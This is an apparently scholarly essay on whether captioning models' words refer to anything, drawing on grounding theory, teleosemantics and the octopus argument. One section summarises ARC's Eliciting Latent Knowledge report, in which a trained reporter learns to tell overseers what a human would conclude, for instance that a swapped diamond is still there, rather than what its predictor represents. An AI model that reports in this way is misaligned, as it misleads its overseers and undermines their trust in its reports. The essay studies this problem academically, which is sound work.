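The search for similar images depends on vectors that carry a good deal of information about the scene. Without that information, the program would retrieve captions for unrelated scenes. If each detail in a caption has a 70 per cent chance of also holding in a similar photograph, a caption with two details fits about half the time, and one with ten fits about 3 per cent of the time. A current vision-language model that gets ten details right can't be copying the whole description, though it may still build it from familiar pieces.

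### The coyote

Imagine that annotators call a clearly visible coyote "dog" 80 per cent of the time and "coyote" the other 20 per cent. If a model gives "dog" the probability $q$ and "coyote" the rest, its expected cross-entropy loss on that word is

$$L(q) = -0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1 - q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.8$, where the model copies the annotators' split, and is about 0.50 nats (the unit for losses that use the natural logarithm). A model that puts 99 per cent on "coyote" has $q = 0.01$ and an expected loss of about 3.69 nats, more than seven times as much. Training therefore moves the model away from the right answer and towards the annotators' error. Collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the 80 per cent. If the model then outputs the most likely word, it will write "dog" for every such coyote and be wrong more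 often than the annotators were.

Yet a model can copy this split only if it can tell which animals are coyotes. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs show dogs that annotators always call "dog", and the other 10 show coyotes. A model that can't tell the animals apart does best by giving "coyote" a probability of 0.02 for every photograph, for an average loss of about 0.098 nats. If it can tell them apart, it can reduce that loss to about 0.050 nats by giving "coyote" a probability of 0 for the dogs and 0.2 for the coyotes. Training thus rewards the model for separating coyotes from dogs, while also rewarding it for writing "dog" most of the time for both. The model may therefore contain information about the coyote that doesn't appear in its captions.

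However, the model may not learn the distinction a zoologist would make. If annotators mostly write "coyote" when the background is desert, detecting desert will also lower the loss.

### Two kinds of reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this gap between what a system represents and what it reports. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes the start of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

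Two very different reporters would have the same loss in this training as long as the people who label the cases are always right. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the recording and the plan. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the predictor represents the swap, the direct translator outputs "no", while the human simulator outputs "yes" because a person watching the recording would still see a diamond. If the labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator because it copies the mistake.

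When the annotators call a coyote a "dog", they make a mistake of this kind. A captioning model that distinguishes coyotes from dogs internally but writes "dog" for both behaves like a human simulator. The comparison is imperfect because the predictor in the vault may have information that people lack, whereas annotators and captioning models look at the same photograph. Annotators and models should therefore disagree less often than people and the predictor do, mainly when annotators are hurried or inexpert.

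Better labels only partly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider getting them from the person who operated the vault and knows what happened. The equivalent for captions would be a zoologist who had examined the animal. Her captions would remove the reward for writing "dog", but the model could then learn to predict what the zoologist would write, including her mistakes. The two kinds of reporter would differ on fewer photographs, and we still wouldn't know which kind we had.

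### Mimicry and gaming

Some philosophers have argued more generally against treating human-like output as a sign of human-like states. They mostly discuss consciousness, but part of their reasoning also applies to captions. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, define mimicry through three traits. The original has a visible trait $S_1$ that normally indicates a further feature $F$. The mimic has a visible trait $S_2$ that resembles $S_1$ because of how some receiver reacts to the resemblance. For example, a monarch butterfly's wing pattern ($S_1$) indicates that it is toxic ($F$). A viceroy has a similar pattern ($S_2$) because predators avoid what looks like a monarch, so the pattern alone is poor evidence that the viceroy is toxic.

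For captions, $S_1$ is the annotator's word "dog", $F$ is her recognition of a dog and $S_2$ is the model's word "dog". Cross-entropy training selects the model's word for its resemblance to hers. Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar point about language models that learn by matching human text. Changing the text would change the output even if the world stayed the same, but changing the world would not change the output if the text stayed the same.

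Only the first half of this applies fully to captioning models. Different annotators would have taught the model different words for the same scene, as the coyote example shows. But changing the scene changes the picture, and often the caption too. The mimicry argument is therefore stronger against the model's choice of words than against the idea that its states track the scene.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a related "gaming problem" in an essay about sentience, the capacity to feel, on the York University news site YFile (2023). A system trained on human data can reproduce the behaviour that people find convincing, without any intention to deceive, and that behaviour is then no longer evidence of sentience. One example is a robotic patient for training doctors, which registers pressure and produces a pained expression modelled on a typical human response. Octopuses and crabs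 don't learn from human data how to persuade us, so their behaviour remains useful as evidence.

When a person's caption includes phrases such as "I can see" or "it looks as if", they suggest that the person has looked at the picture. But LLaVA learned to write this way from GPT-4's answers about pictures that GPT-4 had never received, so the same phrases from LLaVA are no evidence of anything like seeing.

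Neither argument shows that the model lacks the relevant state. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic may have $F$, and that having $F$ may even be the easiest way to produce $S_2$. They argue that the resemblance alone doesn't show that the mimic has $F$. Someone who thinks a captioning model has such a state needs either direct evidence, such as experiments on its inputs or internal states, or an argument that it couldn't write these captions without that state.

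### New scenes, compression and children

One such argument is based on models' success in captioning new pictures, for which they can't simply look up a stored caption. Vinyals and colleagues found that about half of their model's fifteen best captions for a picture were new sentences, with BLEU scores similar to the rest. But Zitnick and colleagues note that people take similar photographs, so even in random samples from the web, many test images closely resemble training images.

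Unusual scenes provide better evidence. If the training captions always put dogs on top of sofas and the model correctly writes "a dog lying under a sofa", familiar wording doesn't explain the success well. But the success still doesn't show whether the model is tracking the scene or predicting what an annotator would write, because an annotator would also write "under" for this scene.

Another argument is based on compression. Thirty animals, thirty places and ten postures make 9,000 combinations. A program that stored a wording for each combination would need 9,000 entries, while one that recognised animals, places and postures separately would need 70. Since the scene is a hidden cause of the captions, a network with limited capacity should do better by representing the scene than by memorising wording. Christiano and colleagues find a similar hope plausible for the vault. The predictor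 must already understand the situation, so translating that understanding may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

But annotators' habits are also a hidden cause of captions. Once a model represents the coyote, it needs to learn only one more regularity, which is to give "dog" a probability of 80 per cent. This lowers its loss by about 3.2 nats per coyote compared with putting 99 per cent on the right word. In the vault case, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers situations where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Compression is a good reason to expect the model to contain information about the scene, at least where that information affects what annotators write, but a much weaker reason to expect the model to output the truth when annotators don't.

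Children also learn words from other people's descriptions, and we don't treat them as mere mimics. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that when an adult says "blicket" in front of a blicket, a child who repeats the word does so because she understands that it refers to the object. A defender of captioning models could object that this assumes the child has an understanding that the model lacks. But we have other evidence that the child understands, because she can fetch the blicket, look for it when it is missing and protest when somebody calls a cat a blicket.

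A child whose neighbours call coyotes dogs will probably do the same. Later she may hear one howl or find it in a field guide, and start saying "coyote" even if the neighbours don't. Cross-entropy training on captions gives a model no such way to correct its words independently of the captions. Still, the comparison shows that learning from human descriptions doesn't rule out meaning. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that their argument would not apply to models that learned mainly by engaging with the world and succeeding or failing.

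### What agreement supports

A matching caption favors one explanation over another to the extent that it is more probable under that explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the caption's probabilities under them. For a photo of an ordinary dog on a sofa, the matching caption might have a probability of 0.9 under all three explanations. The ratio is then 1, so even a thousand such matches would not change the odds.

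For a photograph of a dog under a sofa, the probability of a matching caption might be 0.9 if the model tracks the scene or predicts annotators well, but only 0.1 if it follows familiar word patterns. Three independent matches on similarly unusual scenes would shift the odds against the word-pattern explanation by a factor of $9^3$, or 729. Agreement across many varied and unusual photographs is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the picture in some detail. It also gives people a reason to rely on the captions wherever annotators are usually right, whether or not the model means anything by them.

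On the coyote photographs, matching the majority caption is evidence that a model is predicting what annotators write rather than reporting which animal is shown. A model that reproduces the annotators' split writes "dog" with probability 0.8, while one that puts 99 per cent on "coyote" writes it with probability 0.01. Each "dog" therefore favours the first explanation by 80 to 1.

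## What the words in a caption refer to

Suppose a captioning model has an internal state that becomes active whenever a photograph contains a dog. That state might be only a sign of dogs, as a rash is a sign of measles, and the word "dog" that it leads to might not be about anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked what could connect a computer's symbols to the things they seem to name.

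### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad was writing about an older kind of AI program, which handles symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. One rule might replace "dog" with "animal", and anyone could follow it without knowing what either word means. The program's output has derived meaning because people can read it as a statement about dogs. Harnad wanted to know how the symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on people reading them this way.

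Harnad illustrated the problem with someone who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. He called this a merry-go-round because each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, never to the thing it names.

An illustrated dictionary helps a human learner because she can already see a dog in the picture. A captioning model, unlike a text-only model, gets pictures along with words, but it receives them as grids of numbers, which at first are just more strings of symbols. Something still has to make those numbers, or the vector that the encoder computes from them, stand for a dog.

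Harnad's own solution is to connect some words to the world through the senses and action. He explains in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough for a learner to get the rest of the dictionary from definitions. To ground a word directly, a system must be able to recognise and manipulate the things the word refers to. A captioning model can do a little of this, since it can sort pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, but it can't follow a dog or feed one. Harnad thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot might succeed.

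### Five things called grounding

Researchers now use "grounding" for several relations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five of them and restates Harnad's problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. The third column below applies each relation to the photograph of the dog on the sofa.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
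|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with something in the world | "Dog" with the animal on the sofa |
| Sensorimotor | A word with sensory or motor states in the same system | The vector for "dog" with the vectors that the encoder computes for furry, four-legged shapes |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Dog" with "pet", "bark" and "animal" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word with another's | A reader asks whether "sofa" includes the armchair, and the model and the reader settle on a usage |
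| Epistemic | A word with stored information | "Dog" with an entry about breeds in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière single out referential grounding because the other four relations connect one representation to another and leave open what the second one is about. An entry about breeds, for example, is only more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that words like "and" may be an exception. In "a dog and a cat", "and" doesn't name anything, and its role in reasoning may be all the meaning it has.

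Sensorimotor grounding is not enough for an image model's words to refer to things in the world. A program that draws a box around the part of a picture that goes with "dog" has only connected a word to some pixels. The 2023 preprint makes this point with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. Scientists collect recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network's words would have extremely rich connections to sights, sounds and movements, but the network would still have only recordings, and its task would still be to predict more of them.

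Harnad, who read the preprint's abstract and skimmed the rest, replied that his problem had always been about referents. The two sides seem to mean different things by sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière mean a link between states inside a system, while Harnad means an ability to deal with actual things, such as dogs. The pair's argument works against the link but not obviously against the ability. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a third position, that any reference in language models would come from the traces that people's use of words has left in text.

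### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by what it is for, to say what referential grounding requires. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea all developed such theories. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from the work of the last three, one about information and one about selection.

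A state carries information about dogs if it correlates with dogs because of some causal connection, as smoke correlates with fire. Suppose that one photograph in ten contains a dog, and that the dog state is active for 90 per cent of those photographs and 2 per cent of the others. When the state is active, the probability of a dog is

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9} \approx 0.83$$

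The state raises the probability of a dog from 10 to 83 per cent, so it carries a good deal of information about dogs. But many things carry information without being about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, though nobody thinks they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. The dog state must affect the caption, and must do so because it correlates with dogs.

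This still leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose the 2 per cent are cats in dim light. We would like to say that the state misrepresents these cats as dogs, but we could also say that it carries information about "a dog or a cat in dim light" and is accurate every time. Whatever activates the state, we can always find a description broad enough to cover it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

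The selection condition narrows the description based on history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals alive and so explains why animals still have hearts. In the standard example for representation, a detector in a frog's visual system fires when a fly passes, and the frog's tongue strikes. The detector also fires at small pellets, but the frog's ancestors survived because it led them to flies, and pellets fed none of them. The detector's function is therefore to indicate flies, and it misrepresents when it fires at a pellet.

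Learning can play the same role as evolution. If training preserved the dog state because it occurred with dogs, then activating it for a cat is an error, even if we can invent a description broad enough to cover both animals. Such errors can even be common. An animal's predator alarm can be false most of the time and still have the function of indicating predators, because missing a real predator is so harmful.

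### The dog, the pixels or the annotator

The dog state correlates with more than dogs. A dog lay on a sofa, light from it reached a camera, and the camera stored a pattern of pixels. An annotator looked at the picture and typed "a dog lying on a sofa". The state could represent the dog, the dog-like pixels or what an annotator would type. These occur together in most photographs. The table below gives three photographs in which they don't, although the dog state is active, and shows whether the state would be right or wrong under each interpretation.

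| Photograph | If it represents dogs | If it represents dog-like pixels | If it represents what an annotator would type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A china dog that fools everyone | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A coyote that looks different from a dog but that annotators call "dog" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A dog in the background that annotators leave out | Right | Right | Wrong |

The same puzzle arises for the frog, whose detector might represent flies, food or small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't worry much about such puzzles, because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations, which only have to give the content that helps explain what a system does. That seems reasonable for frogs, since it rarely matters which description we choose. The choice matters more for captions, because it determines whether a model that calls a coyote a "dog" has made a mistake.

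In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model that receives pixels as input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in those pixels. So to work out what the words in a caption refer to, we have to look at what each kind of training rewards.

### What each kind of training selects for

A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, but predicting "dog" lowers a captioning model's cross-entropy loss just as much for a china dog as for a real one, as long as the annotator typed "dog". The typed word determines the model's success as food determines the frog's, which is a reason to think that the model's dog state represents what annotators type. Using CIDEr as the reward doesn't change this, because CIDEr still compares the model's captions with the reference captions. CapRL uses an answer key instead, but the key usually comes from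 a vision-language model, which could also mistake a china dog for a real one.

This conclusion may be premature, because a state can serve one purpose by serving another. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, such as predicting the next token, from an ultimate function that it fulfils by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. A captioning model has the proximate function of producing the words that annotators would write. It might also have the ultimate function of describing the scene, but only if its training gave it that function.

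Some researchers doubt that CLIP's training establishes what words refer to, because they find no clear standard of success beyond matching each image with its text. Suppose that only one image-text pair in a batch involves a dog, and that its text mentions a lead. If the lead is enough to find the right text, the match succeeds whether or not CLIP has represented the dog. CLIP does connect words with image features, which gives it a limited form of sensorimotor grounding.

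On their account, vision-language models such as Flamingo and LLaVA have whatever reference their language model had before anyone connected it to an image encoder. The language model's dog state may already be about dogs because of the people who wrote its training text, and the encoder only gives pictures a way to activate it. Similarly, if an electrician wires a fire bell to a new smoke detector and burnt toast sets it off, the alarm is false because the new wiring didn't change what the bell means. A coyote that activates LLaVA's dog state would likewise cause an error, regardless of what annotators call coyotes.

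It would be a neat solution, but it has two weaknesses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière assume that the language model stays frozen while the connection to the encoder is trained. This is true of Flamingo, but LLaVA's second stage of training also updates the language model. That stage trains the model to reproduce GPT-4's wording and could change the function of its internal states.

Inherited reference is also only to dogs in general, whereas a caption describes the animal in one photograph. Since text written before the photograph existed can't link the caption to that animal, the link must come from the animal through the camera and the image encoder. So the visual connection probably contributes more to what a caption refers to than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow.

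They think the clearest route to reference is tuning for factual accuracy. If the judges in preference tuning care only about truth, success depends on the facts, and the states that survive tuning do so because they carry information about those facts. For captions, a judge looking at a photograph of a dog on a sofa would prefer "a dog lying on a sofa" to "a cat lying on a sofa". If she recognises coyotes, a caption that calls a coyote a "dog" no longer succeeds.

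The model doesn't have to become perfectly accurate. If its fork state has the function of tracking forks, an invented fork is a misrepresentation by the model, and not only a false sentence for the reader. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim this only for domains where tuning emphasised accuracy, so tuning on medical questions would do little to give a sofa state the function of tracking sofas. A judge who has only the photograph will also accept the word "dog" for a china dog that fools her, while someone who had been in the room could set a stricter standard.

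Robots can get closer to the frog's situation. A robot learning to feed a dog fails if it puts the bowl in front of a china dog. In the Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with records of actions. They think this training selects some of the system's states because they help it act successfully. Attaching an already trained language model to a robot adds nothing by itself, because the robot's failures never change the model.

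### The revised argument and the untrained duplicate

In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning. They gave a smaller role to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, and treated models without such tuning as less obvious candidates for reference. In a June 2025 revision, they extended the main argument to preference tuning in general. They also argued, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in limited domains such as board games. The published paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. In its abstract, they no longer single out models tuned with human feedback, and they claim that language models can meet both conditions.

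The 2025 revision also compares a normally trained model, $M_1$, with an untrained duplicate, $M_2$, whose random initial parameters happen to match those of $M_1$ exactly. The two models would have the same internal states and write the same caption for every photograph. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the states of $M_2$ refer to nothing. Dogs played no part in producing them, and no selection gave them a function, so nothing makes one output correct for $M_2$ and another incorrect. Even brief training could start to change that.

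In a variant, $M_1$ learns to predict text and then undergoes preference tuning, while $M_2$ learns only to predict text but by luck ends up with the same parameters. $M_2$ then has only as much reference as text prediction can provide.

Nobody will ever come across such a duplicate. If every setting is equally likely, a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has one chance in $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of matching another. An ordinary copy of a model is different because its parameters come from the original's training.

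No test of outputs or internal states could tell $M_1$ from $M_2$, so if selection matters, experiments on a finished model can't settle what its words refer to. They can show what information a state carries and whether the model uses it, but we would also need to know how the model was trained. Some people will find it absurd that "dog" means something in one model and nothing in its exact duplicate. They can reject the selection condition, but then they need another way to explain mistakes.

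### Is fine-tuning too marginal?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, could determine whether a model's states are about anything. Language models can already do a great deal before fine-tuning, so it isn't what makes them impressive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have meaning. Simple animals have states that represent things, while a complex system might produce impressive output without any. I think this answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but not a related one. A dog state probably exists before fine-tuning, and if the tuning mostly changes the model's tone, the state may have survived for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that tuning also selects a state by leaving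 it in place when it helps. That is plausible only if the tuning would have changed an unhelpful state, which depends on how many of the judged answers involved dogs.

### Is the link to the world borrowed?

Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics works for frogs because the world itself selects the frog's states, and the standard of success is the frog's own need to eat. Language models lack this, and their training selects for adequate language instead. Human raters may check facts, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. In his view, the raters are the ones connected to the world, and any connection the model has is derived from theirs.

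Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly goes away, but a text-trained model's states depend on what people wrote about flies, whether or not any flies are around. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where it still generates suggestions that they step outside for fresh air until they have written enough new text to retrain it.

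The point about coupling is weaker against captioning models. If we remove the dog from the picture, the dog state should become inactive, much as the frog's detector does. But the state is coupled to the photograph, so it doesn't change if the dog gets off the sofa after someone takes the picture. Cojocariu denies that a camera helps, because he thinks grounding requires a series of encounters from the system's own place in the world, with something at stake for it. But this follows from his view that grounding is something organisms achieve in experience, which defenders of teleosemantics needn't accept.

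Borrowing a standard may not be a problem either. A sniffer dog learns to find explosives because its handler rewards it, and explosives matter to her rather than to the dog. It still seems right to say that the trained dog can mistake something else for an explosive. Cojocariu could answer that a dog is already in touch with the world before its training. The handler also knows where she hid the sample, so she can reward the dog for finding the explosive itself, while a rater with only a photograph rewards whatever looks right.

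Others may find the account too generous. In a comment on the Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also select the internal states of a PID controller, a simple device that keeps something like temperature steady, because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that very simple systems have states with content. They say neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, and they don't claim that a model with referential grounding understands or knows anything. If they are right, a caption's words could refer to a dog without the model having a mind.

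### Do captions of real photographs already select for tracking dogs?

Coelho Mollo and Millière may be too strict about image models. The dog in a real photograph helps cause both the pixels and the annotator's word, so a model can predict the word well by tracking dogs. They accept a similar argument for text about board games, so they need a reason to reject it for captions.

A made-up example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 photographs have "dog" in the caption, and that 990 of these show dogs while the other ten show coyotes or china dogs. Suppose also that annotators mention every dog, and that we count only the loss for predicting whether the caption contains "dog". A model that ignores the pictures does best by always giving "dog" a probability of 0.1, for a total loss of about 3,251 nats. With a state that is active for exactly the 990 dogs, the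 loss can fall to about 78 nats. With a state that is also active for the ten photographs the annotators got wrong, it can fall to zero. Tracking dogs therefore provides about 98 per cent of the possible reduction in loss, which is a good reason to say that training preserved the state because it tracked dogs.

A critic can reply that the state is useful only because it correlates with the typed word, so the word better explains why the state survived. But the word was predictable from the pixels mainly because the pictures contained dogs, and an explanation that mentions only the word omits this. Neither explanation is clearly wrong, and teleosemantics alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

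A better reply is that photographs offer shortcuts. The legal moves in a board game depend on the position of the pieces, so a model can hardly predict them well without tracking the position. With photographs, a model may be able to predict "dog" from a leash or a lawn almost as well as from the dog itself. Training on captions therefore favors tracking objects only to the extent that shortcuts fail, which happens more often when the photographs are varied and the captions detailed. For CLIP, the argument is fairly good for "dog" but much weaker for "on", because matching images to captions rarely depends on that spatial relation.

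### Four jobs for a theory of content

In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best theory of content for neural networks may differ from the one for animals. A network's states might also have contents that don't match human concepts. The dog state could turn out to track something like "animal that people photograph indoors", for which English has no word. Whatever the theory looks like, they want it to do four jobs, which for the dog state come to this:

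- It should distinguish content from mere correlation. If most dogs in the training photographs are on sofas, the dog state will correlate with sofas too, and the theory should explain why it isn't about them.
- It should explain how error is possible, for example when a cat in dim light activates the state.
- It should identify which internal states have the content. The dog state might be the activity of a single unit or a pattern across thousands.
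- It should help to predict what happens when researchers intervene. If they suppress the dog state, "dog" should disappear from the caption and "sofa" should stay.

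## Meaning without contact with the world

Even if a captioning model's dog state isn't about dogs, the model still writes "a dog lying on a sofa", and readers still learn something from the sentence. Ungrounded meaning is whatever meaning words can have without referential grounding, and it could be any of several things. Two much simpler sources of the same sentence help to distinguish these possibilities.

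In one example, a person looks at some photographs, writes a sentence for each and stores the pairs in a lookup table. When the table receives exactly the same image file, it prints the stored sentence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants on a beach happen to leave tracks that spell "a dog lying on a sofa".

### What a caption could still have

The caption in the ant tracks seems to have no meaning, since nobody wrote it. The lookup table's caption does seem to have meaning, because the table's builder chose the words to describe a photograph. Printing them later by machine doesn't remove their meaning, any more than a printing press removes the meaning of a book.

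Readers could also give the caption a meaning. Anyone who knows English can treat the ant tracks as a description of a dog. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares this to the way people once read omens into the flight of an eagle. This kind of derived meaning requires only that the marks be legible.

Public meaning is what words mean in English, whoever reads them. It also comes from people, who gave the words their use, but it doesn't depend on a reader to supply it. If the builder mistakenly stored our sentence with a photograph of a cat, the printout is false even if nobody looks at it. The ant tracks can't be false in this way because they only resemble an English sentence.

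A word could also get its meaning from its relations to other words. Someone who reads "a dog lying on a sofa" can conclude that an animal is on a piece of furniture. The lookup table can't draw that conclusion, and if its builder changes "dog" to "teapot" in one entry, the other entries stay the same.

| Kind of meaning | Ant tracks | Lookup table | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent by readers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
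| Public meaning of English words | No | Yes, through its builder | Yes, if its words keep their history |
| A role among related words | No | No | To some degree |

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny that a language model can learn meaning from text alone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
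2. The training data of a language model contains only form, which means marks, sounds, bytes or any other observable version of language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. Understanding $e$ means recovering $i$. Expressions also have a standing meaning that stays the same across uses. They think this must also connect with the world, for example by letting us test whether a sentence is true.

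A story supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it can't connect "bear" or "sticks" with anything.

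Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models would do much better, although most have also had preference tuning, which goes beyond predicting text. The story is therefore a poor guide to what such models can write, but it could still be right about what they mean, because a model might produce a useful answer about bears by drawing on many earlier texts about them.

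The premises can also be disputed. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all, so the first premise depends partly on which definition one chooses. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) imagines an octopus that has also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years. Bender and Koller answer this sort of objection by saying that the amount of text doesn't matter if all of it is form.

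The octopus may have other clues, however. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, discusses how it could use the tides, which it shares with the islanders. If certain words turn up mainly at high tide, a learner that prefers simple explanations could guess what they are about. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus is then no longer learning from form alone, but they would then be conceding that a small amount of contact with the world might help a learner considerably.

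Researchers remain split on whether a text-only model can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that such a model could do so in a non-trivial sense.

### An octopus with photographs

Bender and Koller also consider a model that learns from English text and from a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. At test time it receives a photograph and a question such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They use this test, which they call patently unfair, to make the point that nothing in the training links "dog" to any part of a picture.

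A captioning model's training does provide that link. The training data includes photographs, which aren't a form of language, so the second premise is false of captioning models. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from text paired with photographs. If the octopus received a picture with every message, it could learn to pick out a coconut from a row of photographs, which the original octopus can't do.

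What the octopus could learn depends on which intentions the messages reveal. COCO's annotators intended only to describe the important parts of a scene for a small payment. They weren't requesting anything or warning anyone. An octopus that learned from their captions might recognise the bear and the sticks without understanding that A wanted help.

Children also share attention with the people they learn words from, which a captioning model can't do. Bender and Koller cite research in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen. Captioning models have only photographs and captions, yet they learn to connect objects with labels after a very large number of examples. Shared attention therefore can't be necessary for making that connection, though it may still matter for learning why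 people use the word.

### Reference through a community

The octopus argument is about learning, but words may refer to things even when their user has learned very little about them. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't be what makes the name refer to Peano. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because other people's use of it links him to Peano.

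Something similar holds for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "this is a beech", she has said something false, because her word "beech" refers to whatever tree experts call a beech. Putnam called this reliance on experts deference.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model's input consists of strings, but people produced those strings to talk about things. If that history is enough for Luke's words to refer, it could be enough for the words of a model that has read the same sentence. They claim only that a model's isolation from the world doesn't rule out that its words refer.

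If "dog" in a caption refers to what zoologists count as dogs, as this view holds, then a caption that calls a coyote a dog is false, however many annotators made the same mistake. Theories of internal states left open whether such a caption is false. Enough speakers could eventually change what "dog" means, but a few thousand paid annotators are a tiny fraction of English speakers.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that AI systems can refer to things. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever think the standard theories of this kind are biased towards humans and don't apply to language models without revision. Mandelkern and Linzen see less need for revision.

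Grindrod reaches a similar result by separating theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how language gets its content. He thinks that language models do badly on theories of the first kind, but that this doesn't make their output meaningless, because language depends on a system that exists before any particular speaker. Nobody who says "sofa" has to create its meaning. Grindrod also rejects the idea that a system without beliefs or intentions can produce only derived meaning. He thinks such a system might use words meaningfully in its own right.

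### Taking part or repeating

The history of the words is not enough to make a sentence describe something. If the ants on the beach pushed around fridge magnets printed with English words and by chance lined up "a dog lying on a sofa", the line would describe nothing, even though each word's history leads back to English speakers. The lookup table avoids this problem because its builder composed the whole sentence. A captioning model often writes sentences that nobody has composed before, so something about the model must determine whether they describe anything.

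One candidate condition for reference is an intention to use a word as other people use it. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this condition, since small children refer to things without any thoughts about speech communities. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the speaker only has to represent herself implicitly as using the shared language. They leave open whether a model could do this.

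Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose view Mandelkern and Linzen also describe, think that language models' words refer even though the models don't belong to our speech communities. The words refer, on this view, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. This accounts well for the magnets example, since ants would push meaningless magnets around in the same way, while a model whose training captions were gibberish would write gibberish.

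Grindrod applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names to language models. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers know the thing named and bring new information about it into the practice, while consumers rely on what producers have said. Grindrod suggests that, on this account, language models can use words meaningfully but can't act as producers. Captioning models are harder to classify, because a caption for a photograph that nobody has looked at can tell readers something about a particular dog that no person has ever written down. This resembles a producer's contribution, though a thermometer also supplies new information without taking part in the practice of talking about temperature.

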